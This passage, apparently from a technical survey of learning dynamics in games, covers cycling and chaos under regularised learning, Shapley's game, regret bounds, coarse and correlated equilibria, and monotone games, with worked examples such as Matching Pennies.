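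The two rates cancel, so the product never changes. At $p=0.8$, $q=0.5$, it is $0.16\times0.25=0.04$. Player 2 gains from showing tails more often at this point, so $q$ falls and play moves to (0.5, 0.2), where the product is again 0.04. Play continues through (0.2, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.8) and returns to (0.8, 0.5). With the quadratic regulariser, play passes through the same four points on a circle of radius 0.3.

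*Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies two-player zero-sum games with an interior equilibrium, meaning one where both players use all their actions. It proves that if both players follow the regularised leader in continuous time, almost every trajectory is recurrent, so it returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. This holds even if the players use different regularisers. In larger games the trajectory need not form a closed loop.

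The proof combines two facts. One is that, in every finite game, the dynamic preserves volume in payoff space, where a state records how far each action's total payoff is ahead of a reference action's. In Matching Pennies, for example, player 1's lead for heads grows at the rate $4q-2$, which depends only on player 2's strategy, and player 2's lead grows at the rate $2-4p$, which depends only on player 1's. Since no lead affects its own rate of change, the flow can stretch and shear a region of starting states but cannot change its volume.

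The other fact is that a quantity stays constant and keeps the leads bounded. For the replicator dynamic it is

$$G = -\sum_i\sum_a x^*_{ia}\ln x_{ia}$$

where $x^*$ is the interior equilibrium. Each player contributes to the rate of change of $G$ its current payoff minus what its equilibrium strategy would earn against the opponent's current strategy. The two current payoffs cancel because the game is zero-sum. The other two payoffs also cancel, because all of a player's actions earn the same against the opponent's equilibrium strategy, so these payoffs are just the two players' equilibrium payoffs. In Matching Pennies, $G$ is $-\tfrac12\ln[p(1-p)q(1-q)]$.

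Recurrence then follows from a theorem Poincaré proved in 1890. The flow carries a small ball of starting states to one image after 1 unit of time, another after 2, and so on. These images all have the same volume and all fit into one bounded region, so two of them must overlap. Tracing the overlap back in time shows that some states in the ball return to it.

Outside zero-sum games too, volume preservation prevents an interior equilibrium from attracting all nearby states, because a ball of states around it would have to shrink. *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex* (Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras, 2021) cites a broader result by Flokas and colleagues that in effectively all games, no equilibrium in which some player mixes is asymptotically stable under follow-the-regularised-leader. The volume argument does not apply to pure equilibria, because players approach them by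 letting the leads grow without limit.

If a zero-sum game has no interior equilibrium, $G$ falls as long as players use actions that no equilibrium uses. For example, if player 1 in Matching Pennies has a third action that always loses 2, the probability of that action tends to zero and play approaches a loop between heads and tails. Mertikopoulos and colleagues conclude that play converges to a point only if the game has a single equilibrium, which is pure. Degenerate games need an exception, because players never change their strategies if every payoff is zero. Mertikopoulos and colleagues also extend the recurrence result to networks of players who play a constant-sum game with each neighbour, if the whole game has an interior equilibrium.

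### Harmonic games

Zero-sum is not quite the right label for games that cycle, since a zero-sum game can also have a potential. Candogan and colleagues found a better one by showing that every finite game is the sum of a potential game and a harmonic game. As Legacci, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *No-Regret Learning in Harmonic Games*, define it, a game is harmonic if there are positive weights $\mu_{ib}$, one for each action $b$ of each player $i$, such that at every pure profile $\alpha$

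$$\sum_i\sum_b \mu_{ib}\,\big[u_i(\alpha_i,\alpha_{-i}) - u_i(b,\alpha_{-i})\big] = 0$$

In Matching Pennies, all the weights can equal 1. At heads–heads, player 1 would lose 2 by switching and player 2 would gain 2. At each of the other three profiles, one player would also lose 2 by switching and the other would gain 2, so there is always a player who wants to switch.

Every two-player zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium is harmonic, but harmonic games can have any number of players and need not be zero-sum. Legacci and colleagues proved that almost every trajectory of continuous-time follow-the-regularised-leader is recurrent in every harmonic game. In these games, the replicator dynamic conserves the product of all the players' probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight. In Matching Pennies this product is again $p(1-p)q(1-q)$.

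### Discrete steps spiral outwards

Real algorithms update in rounds. With multiplicative weights and $\eta=0.1$, one round of Matching Pennies moves the players' probabilities of heads from (0.8, 0.5) to (0.8, 0.47), and the product of the four action probabilities falls from 0.04 to 0.0399. Further rounds lower it more, so play drifts towards the edge of the square, where the product is zero.

Legacci and colleagues calculate that, with the quadratic regulariser, every round multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by $1+16\eta^2$ until a probability reaches 0 or 1. This is the same outward spiral as in gradient descent-ascent on $xy$. Starting from (0.8, 0.5) with $\eta=0.05$, player 1 first plays a pure strategy in round 30. Play eventually settles into a perpetual cycle of best responses.

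Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, showed that multiplicative weights moves away from interior equilibria and towards the boundary in zero-sum games generally. Cheung, in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, proved the same independently. Cheung's argument starts from a version of $G$ in which each player's term is divided by that player's step size:

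$$H = -\sum_i\frac{1}{\eta_i}\sum_a x^*_{ia}\ln x_{ia}, \qquad H(t+1)-H(t)\;\ge\;\frac14\sum_i\frac{V_i(t)}{\eta_i}$$

Here $V_i$ is the variance of $e^{\eta_i v_a}$ when player $i$ draws $a$ from its current mixed strategy. It is zero only if all of the player's actions give the same payoff.

1. The variances are never negative, so $H$ never falls.
2. Suppose that $H$ stayed below some ceiling. Then every probability would stay above some positive level, and play would also stay a fixed distance away from every equilibrium.
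3. In that region the sum on the right has a positive minimum, so $H$ would rise by at least a fixed amount in every round and break through the ceiling.
4. So $H$ grows without limit, which requires some probability to approach zero.

This is a step-wise guarantee like those for descent methods, except that it guarantees movement away from the solution. When payoffs lie between −1 and 1, it holds for every step size up to 1/4 and every start that is not an equilibrium. Reducing the step size only delays the drift. If a two-player game has a unique equilibrium and it is interior, play does not settle at the boundary either. Cheung shows that, for small enough steps, at least two probabilities fall below any given positive level and recover above a fixed one infinitely often.

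Bailey and Piliouras argue that the drift persists when players use different or even decreasing step sizes, when they use other regularisers, and when several players form a network of zero-sum games. The drift also affects the actions players take. According to *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021), these actions concentrate around pure profiles, although the equilibrium of a game like Matching Pennies or Rock–Paper–Scissors requires mixing.

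### Shapley's game

Shapley published an example in 1964 in which fictitious play never reaches equilibrium, even on average. Each player has three actions. Player A wants to copy player B, and player B wants to be one action ahead of player A, where action 1 follows action 3. In the simplest version, each player earns 1 for succeeding and 0 otherwise.

| | B plays 1 | B plays 2 | B plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
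| **A plays 1** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A plays 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **A plays 3** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

In the only equilibrium, both players choose each action with probability one third. But suppose play is at (1, 2), where B is ahead. A eventually switches to 2, and B then moves to 3. Play cycles through (1, 2), (2, 2), (2, 3), (3, 3), (3, 1) and (1, 1), then returns to (1, 2).

The players stay at each pair longer than at the one before, because A switches from 1 to 2 only when B has played 2 as often as 1 over the whole history, which keeps growing. In the continuous version of fictitious play, if each stay is $\lambda$ times as long as the last, the condition for switching reduces to $\lambda^3=\lambda^2+1$, so $\lambda\approx1.466$. A full lap then takes about 9.9 times as long as the one before. A single lap always makes up most of the history, so the average cannot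 settle, and the share of rounds in which A has played any one action keeps swinging between about 13% and 59%.

In Matching Pennies, by contrast, each stay in continuous fictitious play lasts equally long, so each counts for less as the history grows and the average converges. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2026) explains that cycles through four pure profiles are special in this way. Krishna and Sjöström had proved that, in two-player games with an interior equilibrium, the average does not converge when the cycle is longer. Fictitious play also converges on average whenever one of two players has only two actions, so Shapley's example could not have been a smaller two-player game.

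Under the replicator dynamic, the time average in Shapley's game approaches the same six-sided path as under fictitious play. Biggar and Papadimitriou prove that, for any number of players, a cycle of pure profiles is stable under one of these dynamics if and only if it is stable under the other. In Shapley's game, the players earn more on the cycle than in equilibrium, because at every pair on the cycle one player earns 1 and the other 0, for a total of 1 per round instead of two thirds.

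The effect of the starting point is less clear. *Fictitious Play in 3x3 games* (2009) states that the cycle attracts an open set of starting points. *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample* (Ganzfried, 2022) reports that play from random mixed strategies reaches the equilibrium about a third of the time in a representative game of this type. That result is hard to reconcile with Biggar and Papadimitriou's account, in which the equilibrium is unstable and nearby play spirals away from it.

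### Chaos

Shapley's cycle is predictable. Sparrow, van Strien and Harris (2007), in *Fictitious Play in 3x3 Games*, added a parameter to the payoffs and found that at a critical value the periodic behaviour breaks down into chaos, in which the players switch back and forth between actions a huge number of times. Chaotic play stays bounded, but trajectories that start almost together drift apart, so it cannot be predicted far ahead.

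Chaos also occurs in zero-sum games and under the replicator dynamic. *Chaos in Learning a Simple Two Person Game* (Sato, Akiyama and Farmer, 2002) gave the first demonstration for a basic two-person game, a generalised Rock–Paper–Scissors. When this game is zero-sum, learning is simple from some starting points and chaotic from others. Chaos is compatible with the conserved quantity $G$ because each player has two free probabilities, so the state has four dimensions. Fixing $G$ leaves three of them, whereas in Matching Pennies it leaves only a curve. When the game is not zero-sum, the chaos that Sato and colleagues found is transient. *Coupled Replicator Equations* adds that if learners gradually forget past payoffs, the result can be limit cycles, intermittent bursts or lasting chaos.

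Andrade and colleagues proved that learning dynamics can be almost arbitrarily complex. For essentially any smooth dynamical system, they can construct a game with one payoff matrix in which the replicator dynamic, with both players starting from the same strategy, approximates that system to any chosen precision. As an example, they embed the Lorenz system, the weather model behind the phrase "butterfly effect". Because the replicator dynamic belongs to the follow-the-regularised-leader family, no general theory of that family can be simpler than the theory of dynamical systems.

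The theorem shows that complicated games exist, but not how common they are. In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) studied typical games by drawing payoffs at random and letting players adapt. Play converged to one or several fixed points, entered limit cycles or became chaotic. For games with many actions, they calculated that the range of learning parameters for which play converges to a stable point shrinks to nothing as the number of players grows.

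Some game structures rule out chaos. *Non-chaotic limit sets in multi-agent learning* (Czechowski and Piliouras, 2023) shows that continuous-time follow-the-regularised-leader can converge or cycle but cannot be chaotic in connected games where every player has two actions and at most one other player affects its payoff. This holds for any payoffs and any number of players. Both restrictions matter, because learning can be chaotic in Rock–Paper–Scissors, which has three actions, and the paper also gives a two-action game with denser connections where learning is chaotic.

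Learners who take large steps can fail to converge even in a game with a potential function. Suppose that many drivers choose between two roads, with travel times $0.4x$ and $0.6(1-x)$ when a share $x$ takes the first. The travel times are equal at the equilibrium, $x=0.6$. If all drivers use multiplicative weights with the same learning rate $a$ and start from the same mixture, the logarithm of the odds for the first road falls by $a(x-0.6)$ each round. Near the equilibrium, each round multiplies the deviation by $1-0.24a$, so the equilibrium is stable only if $a$ is below 8.3. With $a=10$ and a start at 0.7, the share moves to 0.46, 0.77, 0.38 and 0.85, and eventually alternates between 0.31 and 0.89.

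Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, proved that fast learning leads to chaos in games of this kind whenever the two roads have different cost functions. Their result allows drivers to have different learning rates and starting mixtures. The share of drivers on each road, averaged over time, still converges to its equilibrium value, just as 0.31 and 0.89 average 0.6, but an individual driver's time average need not converge. The swings also raise the average cost per driver. In the example this cost is $0.24+(x-0.6)^2$, so alternating between 0.31 and 0.89 makes it about 35% higher than at equilibrium.

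### Limit cycles in min-max algorithms

Designers of min-max algorithms knew that gradient descent-ascent spirals outwards on $xy$, and they developed methods that converge there. The extra-gradient method, for instance, first takes a trial step and then moves from the original point using the slopes found at the trial point. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, showed that a tiny change to the objective can defeat these methods too. Let $x$ minimise and $y$ maximise

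$$xy + \varepsilon\left(\tfrac12y^2 - \tfrac14y^4\right)$$

for a small $\varepsilon$. The only point where both slopes are zero is (0, 0). In continuous time the terms from $xy$ cancel, as before, and half the squared distance from the origin changes at the rate $\varepsilon(y^2-y^4)$. Averaged over a circle of radius $r$, this is $\varepsilon(\tfrac12r^2-\tfrac38r^4)$, which is positive inside the circle with $r^2=4/3$ and negative outside it. Play from either side therefore approaches a cycle close to that circle, which contains no stationary point.

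On $xy$, an extra-gradient step of size $s$ multiplies the squared distance to the origin by $1-s^2+s^4$, so it pulls inwards by an amount proportional to $s^2$. Near the origin, the extra term pushes outwards by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon s$, which is stronger once $s$ is well below $\varepsilon$. Hsieh and colleagues prove that gradient descent-ascent, the proximal point method, extra-gradient, optimistic gradient and a method that estimates slopes from payoffs alone can all converge to an attracting cycle, even with noisy gradients. The probability of this is as close to 1 as desired if the method starts close enough to the cycle and its steps are small enough and shrink to zero at a suitable rate. For constant steps, second-order methods and the adaptive optimiser Adam, the only evidence is from experiments on two objectives, which showed similar failures.

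Their other objective has a stable stationary point near (0.08, 0.4), but an unstable cycle surrounds it and repels learners that approach from outside. Hsieh and colleagues describe this point as the desirable solution, but it is not a Nash equilibrium, because the second derivative of the maximiser's payoff there is about +0.37, so $y$ would gain by moving either way. The first objective has no Nash equilibrium either, so the examples show learners failing to find stationary points, not Nash equilibria. Hsieh and colleagues left open whether such cycles arise in training large networks. Averaging the states along a trajectory works on $xy$, but when they tried it on these objectives, the average converged to a point that is not stationary.

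## Time-average guarantees: what low regret does and does not promise

When two players follow the replicator dynamic in Matching Pennies, their strategies cycle forever, yet over many cycles neither player could have done noticeably better on average with any fixed action. Such time-average guarantees hold in many games where the strategies never settle, and the most basic one holds against every opponent.

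### Regret

A player's regret after $T$ rounds is how much more it would have earned by playing its best single action in every round, if the others had played exactly as they did:

$$\mathrm{Reg}_i(T) = \max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[u_i(a,x_{-i}^t)-u_i(x^t)\right]$$

Here $x^t$ is the combination of strategies in round $t$. Dividing the regret by $T$ gives the average regret. A learning rule is no-regret if its average regret tends to zero or below whatever the other players do, whether they learn too or play at random. Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, even let the opponent see the player's mixed strategy before choosing its own.

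The replicator dynamic has this property, and the proof takes one line. Under it, $\ln x_a$ grows at the rate $v_a-u$, where $v_a$ is what action $a$ would earn and $u$ is what the player earns. Integrating gives

$$\ln x_a(T)-\ln x_a(0)=\int_0^T (v_a-u)\,dt$$

The right side is the player's regret for not having always played $a$. Since $x_a(T)$ is at most 1, the left side is at most $-\ln x_a(0)$. A player who starts with equal probabilities on $k$ actions therefore has total regret at most $\ln k$ and average regret at most $(\ln k)/T$. Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove a bound of this form for every continuous-time version of follow-the-regularised-leader.

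In discrete rounds the bound is weaker. Take multiplicative weights with payoffs between −1 and 1, and let $W$ be the sum over actions of $e^{\eta y_a}$, where $y_a$ is the total that action $a$ would have earned so far. At the start $\ln W=\ln k$. In each round $\ln W$ rises by at most $\eta$ times the player's payoff plus $\eta^2/2$, and at the end it is at least $\eta$ times the best action's total. Combining these facts gives

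$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)\le\frac{\ln k}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{2}$$

With $\eta=\sqrt{2\ln k/T}$, the average regret is at most $\sqrt{2\ln k/T}$. For two actions and 10,000 rounds this is about 0.012.

No such bound is possible without randomisation. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) explains that an adversary who can predict the player's action can give it a payoff of 0 and every other action a payoff of 1. The player then earns nothing, while some action would have earned 1 in at least half of the rounds. Fictitious play is deterministic and can fail even without an adversary. *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* (Viossat and Zapechelnyuk, 2012) describes a game in which two players earn 1 and $\sqrt2$ if both choose L, $\sqrt2$ and 1 if both choose R, and nothing otherwise. If they start on different actions, they always switch in the same round, so they never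 choose the same action and their average regret stays above 0.58.

Regret holds the others' play fixed, although real opponents might have reacted to different moves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an opponent who copies the player's previous move will cooperate for as long as the player does. A player who always cooperates earns 3 per round but has an average regret of 2, because defecting against those same cooperative moves would have earned 5. If the player had actually defected throughout, it would have earned 1 in every round after the first.

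### Zero-sum games

When two no-regret learners play a zero-sum game, their average strategies approach equilibrium. Let $u$ be player 1's payoff, $\bar u$ its average over $T$ rounds, and $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ the two players' average strategies. Payoffs are linear in each player's strategy, so a fixed strategy $x$ would have earned player 1 an average of $u(x,\bar y)$. The average regrets are therefore

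$$r_1=\max_x u(x,\bar y)-\bar u,\qquad r_2=\bar u-\min_y u(\bar x,y)$$

Adding them cancels $\bar u$:

$$r_1+r_2=\max_x u(x,\bar y)-\min_y u(\bar x,y)$$

The right side is the exploitability of the average strategies $(\bar x,\bar y)$, which goes to zero if both average regrets do.

In *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999), Freund and Schapire used a version of this argument, with a learner facing an opponent who always best-responds, to find approximate solutions of zero-sum games. It also gave them a short proof of von Neumann's min-max theorem, which states that neither player gains by choosing second. A player also benefits from low regret when its opponent does not learn. The formula for $r_1$ implies that player 1's average payoff is at least its equilibrium payoff minus its own average regret. This average payoff can be much higher against a weak opponent.

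Suppose both players in Matching Pennies use multiplicative weights with $\eta=0.01$ and start from $p=0.8$, $q=0.5$. After 10,000 rounds, the regret bounds (with $\ln 5$ in place of $\ln 2$ for player 1, who starts with only 0.2 on tails) guarantee that the average strategies have exploitability at most 0.033. The current strategies spiral outwards, and their exploitability never falls below its starting value of 0.6.

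In continuous time, $p$ and $q$ each average exactly one half over a lap. Player 1's log-odds $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ change at the rate $4q-2$ and return to their starting value after each lap, so $4q-2$ averages zero over the lap, which gives the result for $q$. The same argument with player 2's log-odds gives it for $p$.

### Coarse correlated and correlated equilibrium

The derivation needs payoffs that sum to zero, since otherwise the average payoffs do not cancel. Singh and colleagues proved that in every two-player, two-action game, average payoffs under gradient ascent with infinitesimal steps converge to those of some Nash equilibrium. Similar results do not hold for learning rules in general once there are three actions. In Shapley's game, for example, the players earn more on the cycle than in equilibrium.

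What low regret does control in every finite game is the distribution of joint play. Record the share of rounds in which each combination of actions occurred and call this distribution $\sigma$. It is a coarse correlated equilibrium if, for every player $i$ and every fixed action $a'$,

$$\mathbb E_{a\sim\sigma}[u_i(a)]\;\ge\;\mathbb E_{a\sim\sigma}[u_i(a',a_{-i})]$$

If a mediator draws a combination of actions from $\sigma$ and tells each player its part, the inequality means that no player would rather commit to a fixed action before hearing its part. It also means that player $i$ has no positive regret. The distribution of play is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium exactly when no player has positive regret, and it approaches the set of such equilibria if all average regrets vanish. It need not converge to a single equilibrium and can keep moving within the set.

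In a correlated equilibrium, the players must also be willing to follow the mediator after hearing their own part. For every action $a_i$ that the mediator may recommend and every alternative $a_i'$,

$$\sum_{a_{-i}}\sigma(a_i,a_{-i})\left[u_i(a_i,a_{-i})-u_i(a_i',a_{-i})\right]\ge0$$

Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Linear inequalities define the sets of correlated and coarse correlated equilibria, so linear programming can find a point in either set quickly when the payoff table is given. No efficient method is known for finding Nash equilibria of general games.

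Hartline separates the three concepts with a version of Rock–Paper–Scissors in which a win is worth 1, a loss −1, and a tie −6 for each player.

- In the only Nash equilibrium, both players mix evenly, tie a third of the time and earn −2 on average.
- Mixing evenly over the six pairs without a tie is a correlated equilibrium worth 0 to each. A player told to play paper knows that the opponent will play rock or scissors, and any switch risks a tie.
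- Mixing evenly over scissors–paper and paper–scissors is only a coarse correlated equilibrium. It also pays 0, and no fixed action would earn more. But a player told to play paper knows that the opponent will play scissors, and would switch to rock.

If the players take turns to best-respond, they cycle forever through the six action pairs that are not ties, so the distribution of play is the correlated equilibrium even though the actions never settle. Each player's average strategy is the even mixture. If the players used these averages independently, their expected payoff would again be −2, because averaging each player's strategy separately discards the coordination that kept them from tying.

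Correlated equilibria correspond to a stronger kind of regret, called swap regret. This is how much a player would have gained from the best rule of the form "whenever I played $a$, play $f(a)$ instead", where $f$ may change several actions at once. Blum and Mansour showed how to turn any no-regret rule into one with vanishing swap regret. The player runs one copy of the rule for each of the $k$ actions, and each copy recommends a mixture. The player then uses a mixture $\alpha$ for which choosing copy $a$ with probability $\alpha_a$ and following its recommendation gives $\alpha$ again. Copy $a$ receives the payoffs multiplied by $\alpha_a$, so its low regret means that replacing $a$ by any other action would have gained little.

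Players can beat the $1/\sqrt T$ rate when they all learn in a predictable way. Farina (2024) explains optimistic rules, which use the latest payoffs as a forecast of the next ones, in the lecture notes *Learning in games*. If both players in a zero-sum game use such a rule, the sum of their regrets stays below a constant, and the exploitability of their average strategies falls like $1/T$. General games are harder because the largest single regret determines the distance from a coarse correlated equilibrium, but rates of $1/T$ up to logarithmic factors are also known for them.

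### Chaotic play with low regret

The regret bound for the replicator dynamic assumes nothing about the payoffs $v_a$ or how they change over time. It is therefore the same whether play converges, cycles or becomes chaotic, so a good regret bound is no evidence that play converges.

Play can be chaotic even when every player has low swap regret. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) constructs a six-player game with two actions per player by joining a chaotic three-player system to a copy of itself. When the two halves start in the same state, the replicator dynamic is chaotic, yet each player's swap regret falls like $1/T$ and each player's average strategy converges to its part of a Nash equilibrium. With only two actions, low external regret implies low swap regret, because the gain from exchanging both actions is the sum of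 the two gains from always playing one of them.

The chaos requires perfect symmetry between the halves, which a random starting point would not have. In simulations with a tiny asymmetry, play left the chaotic region and ended in one of several cycles on the boundary of the strategy space. The size and direction of the asymmetry determined which cycle.

### Dominated strategies

An action is strictly dominated if some other strategy earns more whatever the opponents do. Players should never use such an action, but a coarse correlated equilibrium can put all its probability on strictly dominated actions. In an example by Viossat and Zapechelnyuk, two players each earn 1 if they name the same letter, A or B. Each letter also has a duplicate, A⁻ or B⁻, which counts as the same letter but reduces its user's payoff by, say, 0.2. A therefore strictly dominates A⁻, and B strictly dominates B⁻.

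Suppose that both players choose A⁻ in half of the rounds and both choose B⁻ in the other half.

| What one player does, if the other changes nothing | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Keeps to the pattern | 0.8 |
| Always plays A | 0.5 |
| Always plays A⁻ | 0.3 |
| Plays A instead of A⁻ and B instead of B⁻ | 1 |

A player who always plays the same action matches the opponent's letter only half the time, and so earns less than by following the pattern. The pattern is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium, and it remains one for any penalty up to 0.5. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player told to play A⁻ would do better by playing A.

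Common learning rules do not lead to this outcome. Under multiplicative weights, the ratio of A⁻'s probability to A's is multiplied by $e^{-0.2\eta}$ in every round, whatever the opponent does. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk prove that a broad class of no-regret rules eliminates strictly dominated actions in two-player games. Under these rules, a player chooses only actions that it regrets not having played more often.

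However, these proofs depend on how the rules work, and a regret bound alone is not enough. Piliouras and colleagues show that the average regret of some no-regret rules can shrink like $1/T$ while all players use strictly dominated actions in every round, even in congestion games. The letter game shows how this can happen. Suppose each player alternates between A⁻ and B⁻, and switches permanently to multiplicative weights the first time it earns anything other than 0.8. Until the switch, no fixed action would have done better by more than a small constant in total, and after it the usual bound applies, so the rule is no-regret against every opponent. When both players use this rule, each always earns 0.8, so they never switch and play only dominated actions.

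Requiring low swap regret solves this problem, because the swap in the last row of the table gains 0.2 per round. Correlated equilibria never include strictly dominated actions. Recent work has proposed concepts between coarse and ordinary correlated equilibrium, known as semicoarse or proximal correlated equilibria, but Piliouras and colleagues prove that these can still include strictly dominated actions.

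Low swap regret also protects a learner from manipulation. Hartline presents a game by Deng and colleagues in which a leader plays against a learner. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first, and $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, $\varepsilon$ | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

If the leader commits to one mixed strategy and the learner best-responds, the leader cannot earn more than 0. The leader can do better against a learner that uses multiplicative weights, by playing Up for the first half of the game and Down for the second. The learner settles on Left in the first half. Early in the second half, Left loses its small lead and the learner switches to Right, because Middle fell far behind in the first half and catches up only at the very end. The leader earns 2 in almost every round of the second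 half, or about 1 per round overall. The learner's total is close to 0, as good as any fixed action would have achieved, so its regret is low. But its swap regret is about one half per round over the whole game, because Middle would have earned 1 more than Right in each round of the second half. Deng and colleagues proved that, in games like this one with a known payoff table, a leader facing a learner with vanishing swap regret cannot earn more per round in the long run than it could by committing to one mixed strategy.

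### Averaging neural networks

The average-play theorem concerns average strategies, meaning average probabilities of actions. Averaging a neural network's parameters generally does not average the strategies they produce. For example, a network that multiplies its input by $w$ and then by $v$ returns its input unchanged both when $w=v=1$ and when $w=v=-1$. Averaging the two sets of parameters gives $w=v=0$, and that network always returns zero.

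There are three common ways around this. The first is to average the action probabilities, which is easy for a small table but impractical for a game with too many situations to list. The second is to store old versions of the network, draw one at random before each game and use it until the game ends. This reproduces the average exactly but requires storing every version. The third is to train a separate network to imitate the recorded play, which needs only one extra network but is only as accurate as the imitation.

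Players can also make their current strategies equal the average. In *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025), each player runs a no-regret rule internally but plays the running average $\bar x^t$ of the strategies that the rule has produced. The rule needs to know how each action would have done against the strategies that the other players' rules produced but that were not played. In a two-player game, payoffs are linear in the opponent's strategy, so the player can compute these missing payoffs as $t\,v(\bar x^t)-(t-1)\,v(\bar x^{t-1})$, where $v(\bar x^t)$ lists the payoffs of the player's actions against the opponent's average. The method requires all players to use it, and a player with a neural network still needs some way to compute an average.

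### Payoffs that are not concave

If a player chooses the parameters of a network directly, its payoff is usually not a concave function of its choice. Finding the best fixed choice in hindsight is then a hard optimisation problem, so low regret in the usual sense is out of reach in general. In *First-order (coarse) correlated equilibria in non-concave games*, Ahunbay (2025; first version 2024) replaces low regret with a condition on small changes to the players' choices.

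Let $h$ be any smooth, bounded function of player $i$'s strategy, and consider a rule that nudges each strategy $x_i$ a little way along $\nabla h(x_i)$. To first order, the gain in payoff is proportional to $\nabla h(x_i)\cdot\nabla_iu_i(x)$. Under continuous gradient ascent without constraints, $x_i$ moves with velocity $\nabla_iu_i(x)$, so this product is the rate at which $h$ changes, and its average is

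$$\frac1T\int_0^T\nabla h(x_i)\cdot\nabla_iu_i(x)\,dt=\frac{h(x_i(T))-h(x_i(0))}{T}$$

This goes to zero because $h$ is bounded. So in the long run, no nudge of this kind would have helped on average, to first order. Distributions with this property are first-order coarse correlated equilibria. Ahunbay proves a discrete version for projected gradient ascent with steps that shrink like $1/\sqrt t$, on strategy sets such as boxes, spheres and simplices. The remaining gain then shrinks at a rate of about $1/\sqrt T$. If all players use the same step sizes, $h$ may depend on everybody's strategies, and the players' total gain vanishes.

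Low first-order regret is a much weaker condition than ordinary low regret. A player with payoff $x^2$ who starts at $x=0$ has zero gradient and never moves. This player has no first-order regret, even though any move would raise the payoff.

### Average, random, best and last iterates

In two-player zero-sum games, exploitability can measure convergence in four ways. The iterates are the strategies played in each round. The last column shows the result for the continuous loop through $p=0.8$, $q=0.5$ in Matching Pennies.

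| Guarantee | What must tend to zero | On the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Average-iterate | exploitability of the average strategies | tends to 0 |
| Random-iterate | exploitability of each round's strategies, averaged over all rounds | stays between 0.6 and 0.89 |
| Best-iterate | lowest exploitability in any round so far | stays at 0.6 |
| Last-iterate | exploitability of the current strategies | keeps moving between 0.6 and 0.89 |

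A last-iterate guarantee implies a random-iterate one, which implies a best-iterate one. A random-iterate guarantee also implies an average-iterate one, because exploitability in these games is convex. None of these implications can be reversed. The random-iterate measure is a kind of regret that compares play with the best response in each round instead of with one fixed action. A best-iterate guarantee is useful only to somebody who can identify the good round, which requires knowing the game well enough to compute best responses.

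Researchers often proved best-iterate rates, which bound the lowest exploitability within $T$ rounds, by proving random-iterate rates, which bound the average, since the two had always gone together. In *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence*, Cai, Farina and colleagues (2025) found a case where the best-iterate rate is much faster. They studied optimistic multiplicative weights in zero-sum games with two actions per player and an equilibrium that gives every action positive probability, and looked for rates that hold uniformly over all such games with payoffs between 0 and 1. The lowest exploitability within $T$ rounds shrinks at least as fast as $T^{-1/6}$, but for every $T$ there is a game in which the average exploitability over the first $T$ rounds is still at least of order $1/\log T$. In these hard games, one player's equilibrium strategy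 uses an action with a tiny probability $\delta$, and the exploitability stays large for about $1/\delta$ consecutive rounds. For a fixed game, the average exploitability falls at least as fast as $T^{-1/4}\delta^{-1/2}$ as $T$ grows.

The gap between average and current strategies can also depend on what the players observe. When players see only a noisy payoff for the action they took, the exploitability of their average strategies can fall like $t^{-1/2}$, but Fiegel and colleagues proved that the expected exploitability of their current strategies cannot fall faster than $t^{-1/3}$. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the current strategies can reach $t^{-1/2}$ if each player also sees the opponent's action.

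## Recovering convergence of the strategies themselves

Play circles in Matching Pennies and spirals outwards on $xy$ because no useful quantity falls as the players move. We need either a game with more structure or a different update to make the current strategies converge. In both cases, we have to prove convergence by finding a quantity that falls at each step, over a few steps, or on average.

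### Monotone games

As before, $\xi(w)$ lists each player's gradient of its own cost, and gradient steps move $w$ along $-\xi(w)$. A game is monotone if, for any two combinations of strategies $w$ and $w'$,

$$(\xi(w)-\xi(w'))\cdot(w-w')\;\ge\;0$$

Suppose two copies of the game start at $w$ and $w'$, and all players take a gradient step of size $s$. The squared distance between the copies changes by $-2s$ times the left side, plus a term of order $s^2$. In a monotone game, short steps therefore never push the copies apart, to first order. The game is strongly monotone if the left side is at least $m\|w-w'\|^2$ for some constant $m>0$, and short steps then pull any two copies together.

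A game is monotone if its players share one convex cost, or if it is a two-player zero-sum game whose payoff is convex for the minimiser and concave for the maximiser, which includes every finite zero-sum game. The game on $xy$ only just qualifies, since the left side of the monotonicity inequality is always zero. The Prisoner's Dilemma is not monotone. If $p$ and $q$ are the players' probabilities of cooperating, its field is $(q+1,\,p+1)$, and the left side equals −2 for the states (0, 1) and (1, 0). Gradient steps still reach mutual defection, so monotonicity is not necessary for convergence, though it is sufficient under the right conditions.

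Let $w^*$ be an equilibrium where $\xi(w^*)=0$, and let $\xi$ have Lipschitz constant $L$, so that $\|\xi(w)-\xi(w')\|\le L\|w-w'\|$. Expanding the square after one gradient step gives

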